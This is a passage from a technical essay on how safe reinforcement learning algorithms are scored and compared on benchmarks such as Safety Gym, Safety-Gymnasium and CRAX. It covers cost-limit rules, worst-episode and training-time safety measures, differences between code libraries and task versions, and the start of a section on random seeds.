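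A weighted score has the same drawback as a fixed penalty in training, because nobody knows the right weight. The strict rule needs no weight, and it stops an algorithm from making up for dangerous behaviour with a high return. That is a strong reason to use the rule if the limit expresses a real requirement. But Safety Gym's environments don't come with a limit, and Ray and colleagues chose the value of 25 themselves.

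### When a tenth of a point decides the winner

Under the strict rule, a negligible difference in cost can change an algorithm's rank. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25, and the winner on each task is the safe algorithm with the highest return. The table below shows their results for level 1 of CRAX's Point Goal. PPO-PID is PPO with the PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, and PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The last column is return divided by cost.

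| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Safe? | Return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | No | 1.48 |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | No | 0.36 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Yes | 1.38 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 | 24.9 | Yes | 1.37 |
| Sauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | No | 0.36 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | No | 1.33 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | Yes | 1.34 |
| PPO-Cost | 27.1 | 10.2 | Yes | 2.66 |

FOCOPS has the highest return, slightly above even PPO's, at a quarter of PPO's cost. But it exceeds the cost limit by 0.1, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks first with a return 8% lower. It is hard to imagine a use in which a robot with a cost of 24.9 is acceptable and one with 25.1 is not.

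Close calls like this are common because using more of the permitted cost usually allows more reward. Many constrained algorithms therefore target the limit, and a well-functioning Lagrangian method ends up near 25. Five of the eight algorithms in the table finished between 24.8 and 25.2, and whether each one finished above or below the limit was partly luck. In a separate set of shorter runs with otherwise the same settings, FOCOPS won by the same rule, earning 36.8 at a cost of 24.8, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 33.9 at a cost of 23.8.

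A small tolerance would also change the summary of the whole suite. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level, P3O has eight wins, FOCOPS six, CRPO three and PPO-Lagrangian two. If a policy counted as safe up to a cost of 25.5, which is 2% over the limit, three of the winners would change. FOCOPS would gain level 1 of Point Goal from PPO-Lagrangian but lose level 3 of both Reacher Reach and Point Circle to CRPO. FOCOPS and CRPO would then have five wins each, and PPO-Lagrangian would have one. CRPO would count as safe in 75% of combinations, up from 58%.

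A tolerance only moves the cutoff, so an algorithm could still narrowly miss it with a cost of 25.6. But it would stop the ranking from penalizing algorithms that work as designed. A team that knows the rule could also train with a limit of 24 and submit the result to a test with a limit of 25. This would probably reduce return only slightly, and it would make a narrow failure less likely.

Counting wins also ignores the size of each win. On level 1 of Walker Pathway, P3O earned 9,137 and Sauté earned 9,095, a difference of less than 0.5%. On level 1 of Point Push, FOCOPS earned 64.3 and the next-best safe algorithm earned 26.6, yet each result counts as one win. Tomilin and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting how often each algorithm was safe, which gives a quite different order. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of combinations and P3O in 71%. A reader who needs reliable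 safety would choose PPO-Lagrangian, while one who can check each trained policy and reject the unsafe ones might choose P3O.

Dividing return by cost avoids a sharp limit but rewards too much caution, which is a worse problem. The ratio keeps rising as cost falls, even far below the limit, where further caution has no benefit in the constrained problem. It is also undefined for a policy with zero cost. In the table above, PPO-Cost has by far the highest ratio and the lowest return. On level 2 of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Cost had a return of 1,542 and a cost of 0.4, while P3O had a return of 1,786 and a cost of 18.1. Both were safe and P3O did the task better, but PPO-Cost's ratio is about 39 times as high.

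The ratio also depends on arbitrary features of the reward. In Humanoid Height, the robot earns 1 point per step for continuing, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps has a return of almost 1,000. Adding such a bonus doesn't change the order of returns when all episodes are equally long, but it can change the order of the ratios.

### What an average cost hides

All the rules so far use the average cost per episode, which lets good episodes offset bad ones. Whether that matters depends on what the cost represents. The average may be all a user needs if the cost represents wear on a machine. But if a long stay in a hazard destroys the machine, a few very bad episodes are much worse than many mildly unsafe ones.

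This problem can arise even when an environment's physics involves no chance. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested several algorithms on a simulated double pendulum, which the policy must balance from varying starting positions. They designed the task so that better performance tends to incur more safety cost. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the cost limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some episodes, they behaved much like ordinary TRPO.

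To show this, Sootla and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and plotted the median cost, the quartiles and any outliers. On a Safety Gym task, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO performed better on average than Sauté but regularly exceeded the cost limit in individual episodes, while Sauté exceeded it in only a few. Sauté earned about the same return as Lagrangian TRPO in most episodes, but a few very poor ones lowered its average. The two older methods therefore rank above Sauté on average performance but below it on the spread of costs. The limit was the average cost of ordinary TRPO, so a policy could meet it on average with little or no change in behaviour. This makes the test useful for studying bad episodes but poor for measuring how well an algorithm lowers average cost.

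Quantiles can express the same information as a number. The 90% quantile of cost is the level that nine episodes in ten stay at or below. A related measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = average cost of the worst α of episodes.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports results in which two algorithms change order when cost is averaged over only the worst half of episodes. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal1, CPO finished with a lower average cost than SAC-Lagrangian, 42.6 against 57.1. Over the worst half of episodes, however, CPO averaged 85.2 and SAC-Lagrangian 83.0. CPO's figure is exactly twice its overall average, so the better half of its episodes had no cost at all, while SAC-Lagrangian's cost was spread more evenly. Both algorithms exceeded the limit of 25,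 so the strict rule would leave them unranked. Each policy was evaluated on only ten episodes, with three seeds, so the gap of 2.2 is weak evidence that SAC-Lagrangian's bad episodes are milder.

Focusing on the worst episodes makes a score more relevant to accidents, but also noisier, because the score depends on fewer episodes. The worst 1% of 100 episodes, for example, is a single episode. Readers can't calculate a quantile from a published average, so they can make these comparisons only if researchers publish either the cost of each episode or the quantiles.

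### Counting episodes without any violation

A stricter measure is how often a policy completes an episode without any unsafe step. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive cost limit is the wrong goal when any violation is catastrophic. They add that the cost an algorithm needs to incur to make progress ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the velocity tasks. In their view, using a positive limit conflates what is safe with what helps the algorithm learn.

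They use two measures, calculated over N episodes with returns R₁ to R_N and costs C₁ to C_N:

- safety probability = (number of episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N
- safe reward = (sum of Rᵢ over episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N

An episode with any violation contributes nothing to the safe reward, but still counts in N.

Ranking algorithms by safety probability can reverse their order by average cost. On the velocity task for a swimming robot, the paper's own algorithm, SB-TRPO, had an average cost of 0.87, while CUP, a method that adjusts each update to fit the cost limit, averaged only 0.14. But SB-TRPO avoided violations in 98% of episodes, compared with 90% for CUP. Dividing average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives a cost per unsafe episode of roughly 40 for SB-TRPO and 1.4 for CUP. SB-TRPO is therefore safer if the first violation destroys the robot, but CUP is safer if each unsafe step does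 a little damage.

The results on level 2 of Point Goal show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten older algorithms from SafePO, the library that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium. They gave the ten older algorithms a cost limit of zero and trained all eleven for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table shows seven of them, including C-TRPO, which is related to CPO and changes the shape of the region that each update must stay within.

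| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |

The same training runs give four different winners, depending on the criterion. Of the eleven algorithms, CUP has the highest return, FOCOPS the highest safe reward and C-TRPO the highest safety probability. SB-TRPO would rank first if the final policies had to meet Safety Gym's usual cost limit of 25, because it has the highest return of the algorithms that meet it.

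C-TRPO's first place on safety probability is the least useful of the four. A negative return on this task means the robot tended to end up further from its goals, and a robot that stays away from the busy part of the arena has little chance of hitting anything. A measure of safety alone can't distinguish such a robot from one that skilfully avoids collisions.

Safe reward is meant to combine safety with usefulness, but FOCOPS has the highest safe reward despite violating safety in two out of three episodes. It earned so much in its safe episodes that they made up for the others. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider an algorithm for best safe reward only if its safety probability is at least 50%. This excludes FOCOPS and puts SB-TRPO first, but it also brings back a sharp threshold, which PPO-Lagrangian misses by three percentage points.

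Safe reward has another flaw: when returns are negative, violations raise the score, because replacing a negative return with zero improves the average. CPO's return was −1.5 and its safe reward was −1.3. A policy that did the task equally badly but violated safety in every episode would score 0 and rank above it. Counting only positive scores, as the authors do when they mark the best safety probability, prevents such policies from winning but doesn't correct the order of policies that score zero or less.

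An algorithm can do well on these measures only if its training goal matches them. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit for four older algorithms from 0 to 15, CPO's safety probability on the swimming task fell from 0.99 to 0.001. On a task where a car circles inside a boundary, it fell from 0.99 to 0.54, while CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. A CPO policy that incurs a cost of 15 in every episode meets its limit but has a safety probability of zero. Comparing it on that measure with an algorithm trained to avoid all violations would reveal little about which learns better. Giving every older algorithm a limit of zero was therefore fairer, although their designers mostly intended them for positive limits.

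On the harder navigation tasks, none of the algorithms came close to perfect safety. SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of Point Goal episodes. If each violation were a catastrophe, all eleven algorithms would be unacceptable on these tasks, and their ranking would be useful only for choosing which approach to develop further.

### Measuring safety during training

The cost rate gives one number for a whole training run. Tomilin and colleagues add a measure that counts only cost above the limit. Write C(t) for the average cost per episode after t training steps, and T for the total number of steps. Then

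cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where the integral runs from the start of training to the end. A value of 0 means that average cost never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means that the average excess over the whole run was half the limit.

Cumulative violation detects swings that the cost rate misses. A run that stays at a cost of 25 has a cumulative violation of 0, while a run that spends half its time at 0 and half at 50 scores 0.5, although its cost rate is the same. But a run that stays at 5 also scores 0, even though it has only a fifth as many unsafe steps as the run that stays at 25. That difference could matter a great deal for a robot that trains in the real world. Both measures also start from averages, so neither shows whether a few episodes were much worse than the rest.

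A companion measure, reward efficiency, shows how early an algorithm learns the task. If R(t) is the average return after t steps and R* is the highest final return of any constrained algorithm in the comparison, then

reward efficiency = (1 / (R* × T)) × ∫ R(t) dt.

An algorithm would score 1 if it reached the best return immediately and stayed there, and 0.5 if its return rose in a straight line from zero to the best return.

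Tomilin and colleagues report both measures for four algorithms on the eight level 1 tasks. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, followed by PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPO-PID at 0.48. But P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any algorithm broke the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the limit of 25 was more than 25. Its final cost there was 19.3, so it appears safe in a table of final results.

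On Humanoid Velocity, the ranking depends heavily on the measure used. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest final return at 2,443, followed by PPO-PID at 2,416, P3O at 1,626 and FOCOPS at 228. All four met the limit at the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, so it ranks first on cumulative violation and last on return. FOCOPS barely learned to walk forward, which made it easy to stay under the speed limit. PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian and learned faster, so a team concerned about safety during training would probably prefer it despite its 1% lower final return. On every task where either of these two methods exceeded the limit, PPO-PID exceeded it by less, as one would expect from a method designed to reduce swings in cost.

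Reward efficiency is awkward for a benchmark that people will extend, because adding a new algorithm can change the order of two old ones. Suppose A scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks, and B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A leads on average, by 0.60 to 0.55. If someone adds an algorithm that doubles the best final return on the first task, A's score there falls to 0.4 and B's to 0.25. B now leads by 0.425 to 0.40, although neither algorithm has changed. Dividing returns by a fixed reference result, as Safety Gym does with PPO, avoids this problem.

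Eckel and colleagues argue that none of the usual measures shows how long each violation lasts. They compare two hypothetical paths along the edge of a forbidden region. On one, the agent stays inside the region for eight steps in a row. On the other, it enters several times, never for more than three steps. The total costs are similar, but the authors consider the longer stay more harmful and less useful for learning, since brief crossings reveal more about where the boundary lies.

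Their measure is the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Between updates, an algorithm collects a batch of one or more episodes. EMCC is calculated as follows:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch, keep the highest of these fractions.
3. Average the results over all batches in one third of training, keeping only the worst 10% of batches.

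In one test, EMCC distinguished two algorithms with the same cost rate. The task was the hardest level of Circle2D, a small environment in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden region. CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In their worst batches, CPO's longest violation lasted a fifth of an episode and WCSAC's lasted half an episode.

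On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian ranked ahead of SAC-Lagrangian on cost rate but behind it on EMCC. Its cost rate was 0.17, against 0.33 for SAC-Lagrangian, so it was unsafe about half as often. But its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.58, against 0.21.

Part of that reversal may come from how EMCC is calculated. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task, and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest of 20 values tends to be larger than a single value, even if the two algorithms behave identically. If episodes within a batch are roughly independent, the worst 10% of 20-episode batches reflect about the worst 0.5% of episodes. For SAC-Lagrangian, the worst 10% of batches are the worst 10% of episodes. The comparison therefore favours SAC-Lagrangian by an unknown amount. This bias can't explain the Circle2D result, because CPO had the larger batches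 there and still scored lower. Averaging over individual episodes instead of batches would remove the problem.

A low EMCC can also result from a policy that has settled on unsafe behaviour. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training. It had learned to drive straight through the forbidden region to the centre, which kept each violation short. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, which here stays flat above the limit and shows that the agent has stopped searching for a safe route.

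## Whether the old method is still the same method

Suppose a team in 2026 wants to show that its new algorithm improves on CPO. The 2017 paper has no results on Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX, which didn't exist yet, so the team has to run CPO again. It usually takes the code from a library where other researchers have rewritten many algorithms in a common style. If the library's CPO behaves differently from the original, or the new environment changes the task, the comparison is weaker evidence of progress since 2017 than it appears.

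### Libraries of older algorithms

Safety Starter Agents, the code OpenAI published alongside Safety Gym in 2019, contains PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and one of Safety Gym's three authors, so this version of CPO comes from people who knew the method well. RL-Safety-Algorithms is a separate collection by Sven Gronauer. SafePO, the library that came with Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, has 16 algorithms, each in its own file. Many of the same researchers built OmniSafe, which covers more methods. CRAX has its own versions of seven safe algorithms, rewritten to run on graphics processors.

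A popular library can in effect define the older methods for everyone who uses it. For example, Wagner and colleagues took all ten of their older algorithms from SafePO.

Ji and colleagues say they checked SafePO's code in three ways: they followed each original paper strictly, compared the code line by line with widely accepted versions where those existed, and compared SafePO's results with those of older codebases. They report that SafePO matches or outperforms the older code and treat this as evidence that their code is correct. But a faithful copy should perform about as well as the original, so if it performs much better, something in the method or its implementation has changed.

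### One algorithm in several codebases

To compare results, Ji and colleagues ran four algorithms on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with at least three seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table below averages their results over the ten tasks, with return as a fraction of PPO's return and cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Algorithm | Codebase | Return | Cost | Return / cost | Tasks within the limit |
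|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 6 |
| CPO | Safety Starter Agents | 0.46 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 3 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 7 |
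| PPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Original code | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.39 | 6 |

CPO's ratio of return to cost is 0.56, 0.27 or 0.17, depending on the codebase. The differences are large enough that CPO beats TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but loses to it in the other two.

SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms, but the ratio is a poor measure of safety. The last column shows that SafePO's versions of the two Lagrangian methods stay within the limit on fewer tasks than the older versions. Its TRPO-Lagrangian breaks the limit on half of the tasks.

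The results for PPO-Lagrangian also depend on the type of task. On the six velocity tasks, SafePO's version has a higher average return than the older Safety Starter Agents code, 0.55 against 0.30, and a lower cost. On the four navigation tasks, the older code has the higher return, 0.34 against 0.28, and the lower cost, 0.73 against 0.92. OpenAI wrote the older code for Safety Gym, which has navigation tasks like these but no velocity tasks.

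The differences on single tasks can be much larger. On PointGoal1, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 1.50 times the limit, while the Safety Starter Agents version finished at 0.77 times the limit and also earned more reward. Whether PPO-Lagrangian appears safe on this task therefore depends on which result a reader sees. Chance may explain part of the gap. OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives PPO-Lagrangian a cost of 25.8 on the same task, or 1.03 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 35.

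On the humanoid velocity task, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's return and the Safety Starter Agents version earned 7%. Both stayed within the limit. Anyone who used the 7% result as the baseline could report a tenfold improvement by running SafePO's version of the same algorithm.

FOCOPS shows a different pattern. SafePO's version and the original code perform similarly on the velocity tasks but differ on CarButton1. There, the original reached 53% of PPO's return at six times the cost limit, while SafePO's version reached 4% at 1.2 times the limit. The original code behaves much like an algorithm that ignores cost, while SafePO's version keeps cost much lower but makes little progress on the task.

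Some findings hold across codebases. In 2019, Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in all three codebases, and its cost was higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's in all 12 cases. A mistake in one library is therefore unlikely to explain CPO's high cost on these tasks. Its return is less consistent. CPO earned more than TRPO-Lagrangian on all four navigation tasks in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, on two in SafePO and on none in RL-Safety-Algorithms. So CPO trades safety for reward in OpenAI's code, but not in general.

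### Coding choices that can change the result

Ji and colleagues don't trace these gaps to particular differences in the code. But a paper's equations leave many decisions to the programmer, and several of those decisions could have large effects.

In CRAX, the humanoid's policy receives 376 inputs, including positions, velocities, inertias and forces, which can differ greatly in size. CRAX rescales each input using its running mean and standard deviation. Without this step, a few large inputs can dominate what the network learns. Scaling should matter less for the Point robot, which has far fewer inputs, most of them lidar readings between 0 and 1. Input scaling might help explain why all three algorithms from Safety Starter Agents earned between 5% and 7% of PPO's return on the humanoid task. CPO handles cost quite differently from the Lagrangian methods, so the cause is probably something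 the three share, such as their inputs, networks or default settings.

Libraries also differ in how they turn the network's output into a command. The policies here produce a mean and a spread for each motor command, then draw a random number from that distribution. The number can fall outside the motor's permitted range. OmniSafe passes it on unchanged and MuJoCo clips it at the motor, but the reward's penalty for large commands uses the unclipped number. CRAX squeezes every number into the permitted range with tanh, a smooth function. Tomilin and colleagues found that an untrained ant started with a return of about −175 in OmniSafe and −10 in CRAX, and they attribute the gap to this difference in handling commands.

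The relative scale of reward and cost matters for Lagrangian methods. If a library multiplies every reward by 0.1 before learning but leaves the costs unchanged, the quantity they maximise becomes, apart from a constant,

0.1R − λC = 0.1 × (R − 10λC).

CRAX scales rewards by 0.1 in its standard settings, so a multiplier λ of 1 penalises cost as heavily, relative to reward, as a multiplier of 10 would without scaling. Because the multiplier adjusts itself, both versions may eventually reach the same balance. But if λ starts at zero and rises at the same speed in both, the agent trained on scaled rewards becomes cautious sooner and probably has fewer violations early in training. CRAX also normalises its estimates of how much better each action was than usual, which can also change the balance.

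A programmer implementing CPO also has to decide how accurately to invert the large matrix in its update, and what to do when a proposed update breaks the limit. Ji and colleagues note that CPO's approximations occasionally produce bad updates. The 2019 Lyapunov paper showed that even a version without CPO's final check on each step can appear in a table under the name CPO.

Many differences have nothing to do with safety. OmniSafe checked its basic algorithms by comparing its PPO with the versions in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries. The table shows average returns on three velocity tasks.

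| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |

Each library has the highest return on one of these tasks. Whether PPO or TRPO does better also depends on the library. On HalfCheetah, PPO had the higher return in OmniSafe and Tianshou, but in Stable-Baselines3 TRPO reached 7,185 and PPO 5,075. Results varied widely between runs, and the libraries' default hyperparameters may explain part of the differences. Still, a new safe algorithm built on one library's PPO can have an advantage or a handicap unrelated to how it handles cost.

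P3O is an extreme case. In OmniSafe's results, it broke the limit on all eight navigation tasks and never earned a return above 1.6, while CPO earned 20.5 on PointGoal1 alone. In CRAX, P3O has more wins than any other algorithm. CRAX starts the penalty coefficient κ at 0.01, can raise or lower it by 10% at a time, and caps it at 50. A coefficient that moves in both directions acts much like a Lagrange multiplier, whereas a fixed one would apply the full penalty from the start. But CRAX also uses different tasks and trains for 50 times as long. The two sets of results can't show which of these differences made P3O successful, so neither library alone is enough to judge whether P3O is a weak method or a strong one.

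### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Even identical code can give different results if the environment changes. Safety Gym controls MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a package that connects the simulator to Python. According to Ji and colleagues, mujoco-py received no updates or support after 2021, and it only works with particular compiler versions. In December 2019 and December 2021, users reported on Safety Gym's issue tracker (OpenAI, *Issues*) that they couldn't build mujoco-py. A copy of Safety Gym's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project's status as "Archive", with no updates expected. Anyone who wants to repeat a 2019 experiment exactly therefore has to assemble old software first.

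Switching to a newer version of mujoco-py can change the task. According to the documentation for Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, users have reported that the contact forces on older versions of its Ant robot are always zero with mujoco-py above version 2.0. The program runs normally and the task has the same name, but the agent no longer senses when its feet hit the ground.

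Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly instead of through mujoco-py. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had oscillated too much while running. A steadier robot is probably easier to steer around a hazard, so the same algorithm might earn more reward or incur less cost on the new PointGoal1 than on the old one. To measure the effect, someone would have to run the same code on both versions.

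The change also affects normalised scores. Safety Gym includes reference results from OpenAI's 2019 PPO runs, which researchers can use to normalise returns and costs. Dividing a new Safety-Gymnasium result by an old Safety Gym reference would compare results from two different robots. Ji and colleagues use new PPO runs as their reference instead.

Safety-Gymnasium fixes some of Safety Gym's bugs, according to its project description, which refers readers to a separate bug report instead of listing them. A user asked for a Safety Gym bug report on the project's issue tracker. Without a list of which tasks each bug affected, a reader can't judge whether an older result depended on a bug.

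The new suite also had bugs. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 0.1.1 fixed an error in how compass readings were defined, 0.1.2 fixed a bug in the camera images, and 0.1.3 fixed an error with random seeds on Windows. Most of the standard results use lidar rather than compasses or cameras, so these bugs probably had little effect on them. They could matter for anyone who used an early version to study learning from images.

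### What a version number covers

Task names end in a version number, such as v0 or v1, so that researchers can tell versions apart. This works well when developers raise the number for every change that affects scores. Safety-Gymnasium did so when it revised the speed limits of its velocity tasks. The table gives both sets of limits from Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation.

| Robot | Limit in v0 | Limit in v1 | Change |
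|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | +371% |
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | +98% |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | +37% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | +11% |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | −40% |

A humanoid that always moves at a speed of 2 incurs no cost in v0. In v1, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, or 1,000 over a full episode, which is 40 times the usual cost limit. For the swimmer, by contrast, a speed of 0.1 is unsafe in v0 but safe in v1. A paper that mentions only "the humanoid velocity task" omits the version, which could reverse a result.

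The developers set each limit at half the top speed PPO reached after a million training steps. The limits therefore depend on how well one version of PPO learned. Versions of PPO from different libraries earn very different returns on these tasks, so another team following the same procedure could easily have set different limits.

The version number is less helpful for navigation tasks. Safety Gym's Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 and Safety-Gymnasium's SafetyPointGoal1-v0 are both v0, although the robot and the underlying software have changed. The bug fixes in versions 0.1.1 to 0.1.3 of the package didn't change the navigation tasks' version number either. To identify a task fully, a paper needs to give the suite, the package version and the task name. Safety-Gymnasium makes this easier by requiring exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0, so people who install the same package should get the same physics.

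### A bridge between Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

CRAX changed much more. Its Point Goal and Point Push tasks are harder than the originals, as described above, and Tomilin and colleagues state that absolute scores on them are not comparable to published Safety-Gymnasium numbers. The same caution is needed for some tasks that look unchanged. Humanoid Velocity at level 1 has the same speed limit in CRAX as in Safety-Gymnasium's v1, about 1.41, but PPO-Lagrangian's return is 2,443 in CRAX's results and 6,624 in OmniSafe's. CRAX scales its rewards differently, uses episodes of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 and trains for 500 million steps instead of 10 million, so the lower return doesn't mean that its robot walks worse.

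Tomilin and colleagues ran one algorithm on closely matched tasks in both suites to check whether CRAX still reproduces the behaviour of the older suite. They chose the ant velocity task because a standard robot and one speed limit define it almost completely. Both suites use a speed limit of 2.62. For Safety-Gymnasium, they used OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with its default settings. For CRAX, they used their own PPO-Lagrangian, turned off the reward scaling and set the episode length to 1,000 steps. For both suites, they used a cost limit of 25, two million training steps and ten seeds.

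Both versions ended with a return close to 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. But CRAX reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less along the way. Tomilin and colleagues note that the two simulators still calculate contacts differently, which matters for a walking robot, and that the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian differ in network size, default optimiser settings and how they produce commands. They call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim that a step in one suite is equivalent to a step in the other.

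The test gives some reassurance, because a serious error in CRAX's ant, its cost signal or its multiplier would probably have produced a different final return or a cost that failed to settle near the limit. It also shows why learning speeds shouldn't be compared between suites. If a new algorithm reached a return of 3,000 after one million steps in CRAX, and a published Safety-Gymnasium curve took 1.9 million, the new algorithm would appear to learn almost twice as fast. But ordinary PPO-Lagrangian already shows the same gain in CRAX.

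The agreement on final return is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the safe algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium earned about the same return on this task. Two quite different algorithms would also have agreed. A task on which returns vary widely between algorithms would be a stricter test of the match.

The test also changed the simulator and the algorithm's code together. The results agreed, but the effects of the two changes might have cancelled out. If the results had differed, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Running the same code in both simulators would separate the effects. The test also covered only the first two million steps, or 0.4% of CRAX's usual training run, and used shorter episodes than CRAX normally does for this task.

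Most importantly for a benchmark, a test with one algorithm can't show whether the two suites rank algorithms in the same order. That would take several algorithms and preferably several robots. CRAX's level 1 speed limits match those of Safety-Gymnasium for five robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. Testing four algorithms on all five, with ten seeds and two million steps per run, would take 400 million steps per suite. Safety-Gymnasium, the slower suite, reached 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, so its half of the experiment would need between 6 and 37 hours of simulation. If both suites ranked the algorithms in the same order, that would be much stronger support for treating the velocity tasks as a continuation of the older ones. The result wouldn't apply to Point Goal or Point Push, which CRAX's designers changed on purpose.

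### Copying numbers or running everything again

A team with a new algorithm can copy the published scores of older methods or run those methods again. Copying takes little compute and uses results from people who often knew the old method best. Copying is reasonable if the new runs use the same suite, package version, task version, cost limit, episode length and amount of training. Even then, the new algorithm's code may differ from the older method's code in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

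In SafePO's results, moving PPO-Lagrangian from Safety Starter Agents to SafePO raised its return by 39% and lowered its cost by 11%, averaged over the ten tasks. If a team built a new algorithm on SafePO's code and compared it with scores copied from Safety Starter Agents, the change of library alone could produce a gain of that size.

Rerunning every method in one library removes most of this problem. Tomilin and colleagues do this in CRAX, where most of the algorithms build on the same PPO, and they point out that this keeps the comparison focused on how each method handles cost. Rerunning is the better choice for a team that wants to know which safety mechanism works best under equal conditions.

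A comparison that uses a shared library tests the library's version of each old method. If that version is weaker than the original, the new algorithm can beat it more easily. The team that proposes a new algorithm also has little incentive to find out why an old one performs badly. And when many papers use the same library, they share its mistakes. If five papers all beat SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, they don't independently confirm progress on that task, because all five used a version that exceeds the safety limit there.

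Before using a library's version of an old algorithm, a team can run it on a task from the original paper and check that it gives about the same result. If the old environment no longer runs, the team can instead compare the original code with the library's version on a current task, as Ji and colleagues did with FOCOPS. A new algorithm then has to beat whichever version did better. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, that is the 2019 code, which reached 66% of PPO's return while staying within the limit. SafePO's version reached 47% and exceeded the limit.

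## How chance and tuning change the winner

Even when two algorithms share a library, an environment and a cost limit, one training run of each isn't enough to rank them. Each run involves random initial network weights, layouts and actions. The seed fixes all of these, and the same algorithm can learn a much better or worse policy with a different seed. Researchers also choose settings such as the learning rate for every algorithm in the comparison, and those choices can affect the results more than the choice of algorithm.

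### Seeds and confidence intervals

Suppose algorithm A earns returns of 30, 34 and 38 with three seeds, and algorithm B earns 26, 28 and 30. A's mean is 34 and B's is 28. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from the mean, is 4 for A and 2 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the mean by

half-width = t × s / √n,

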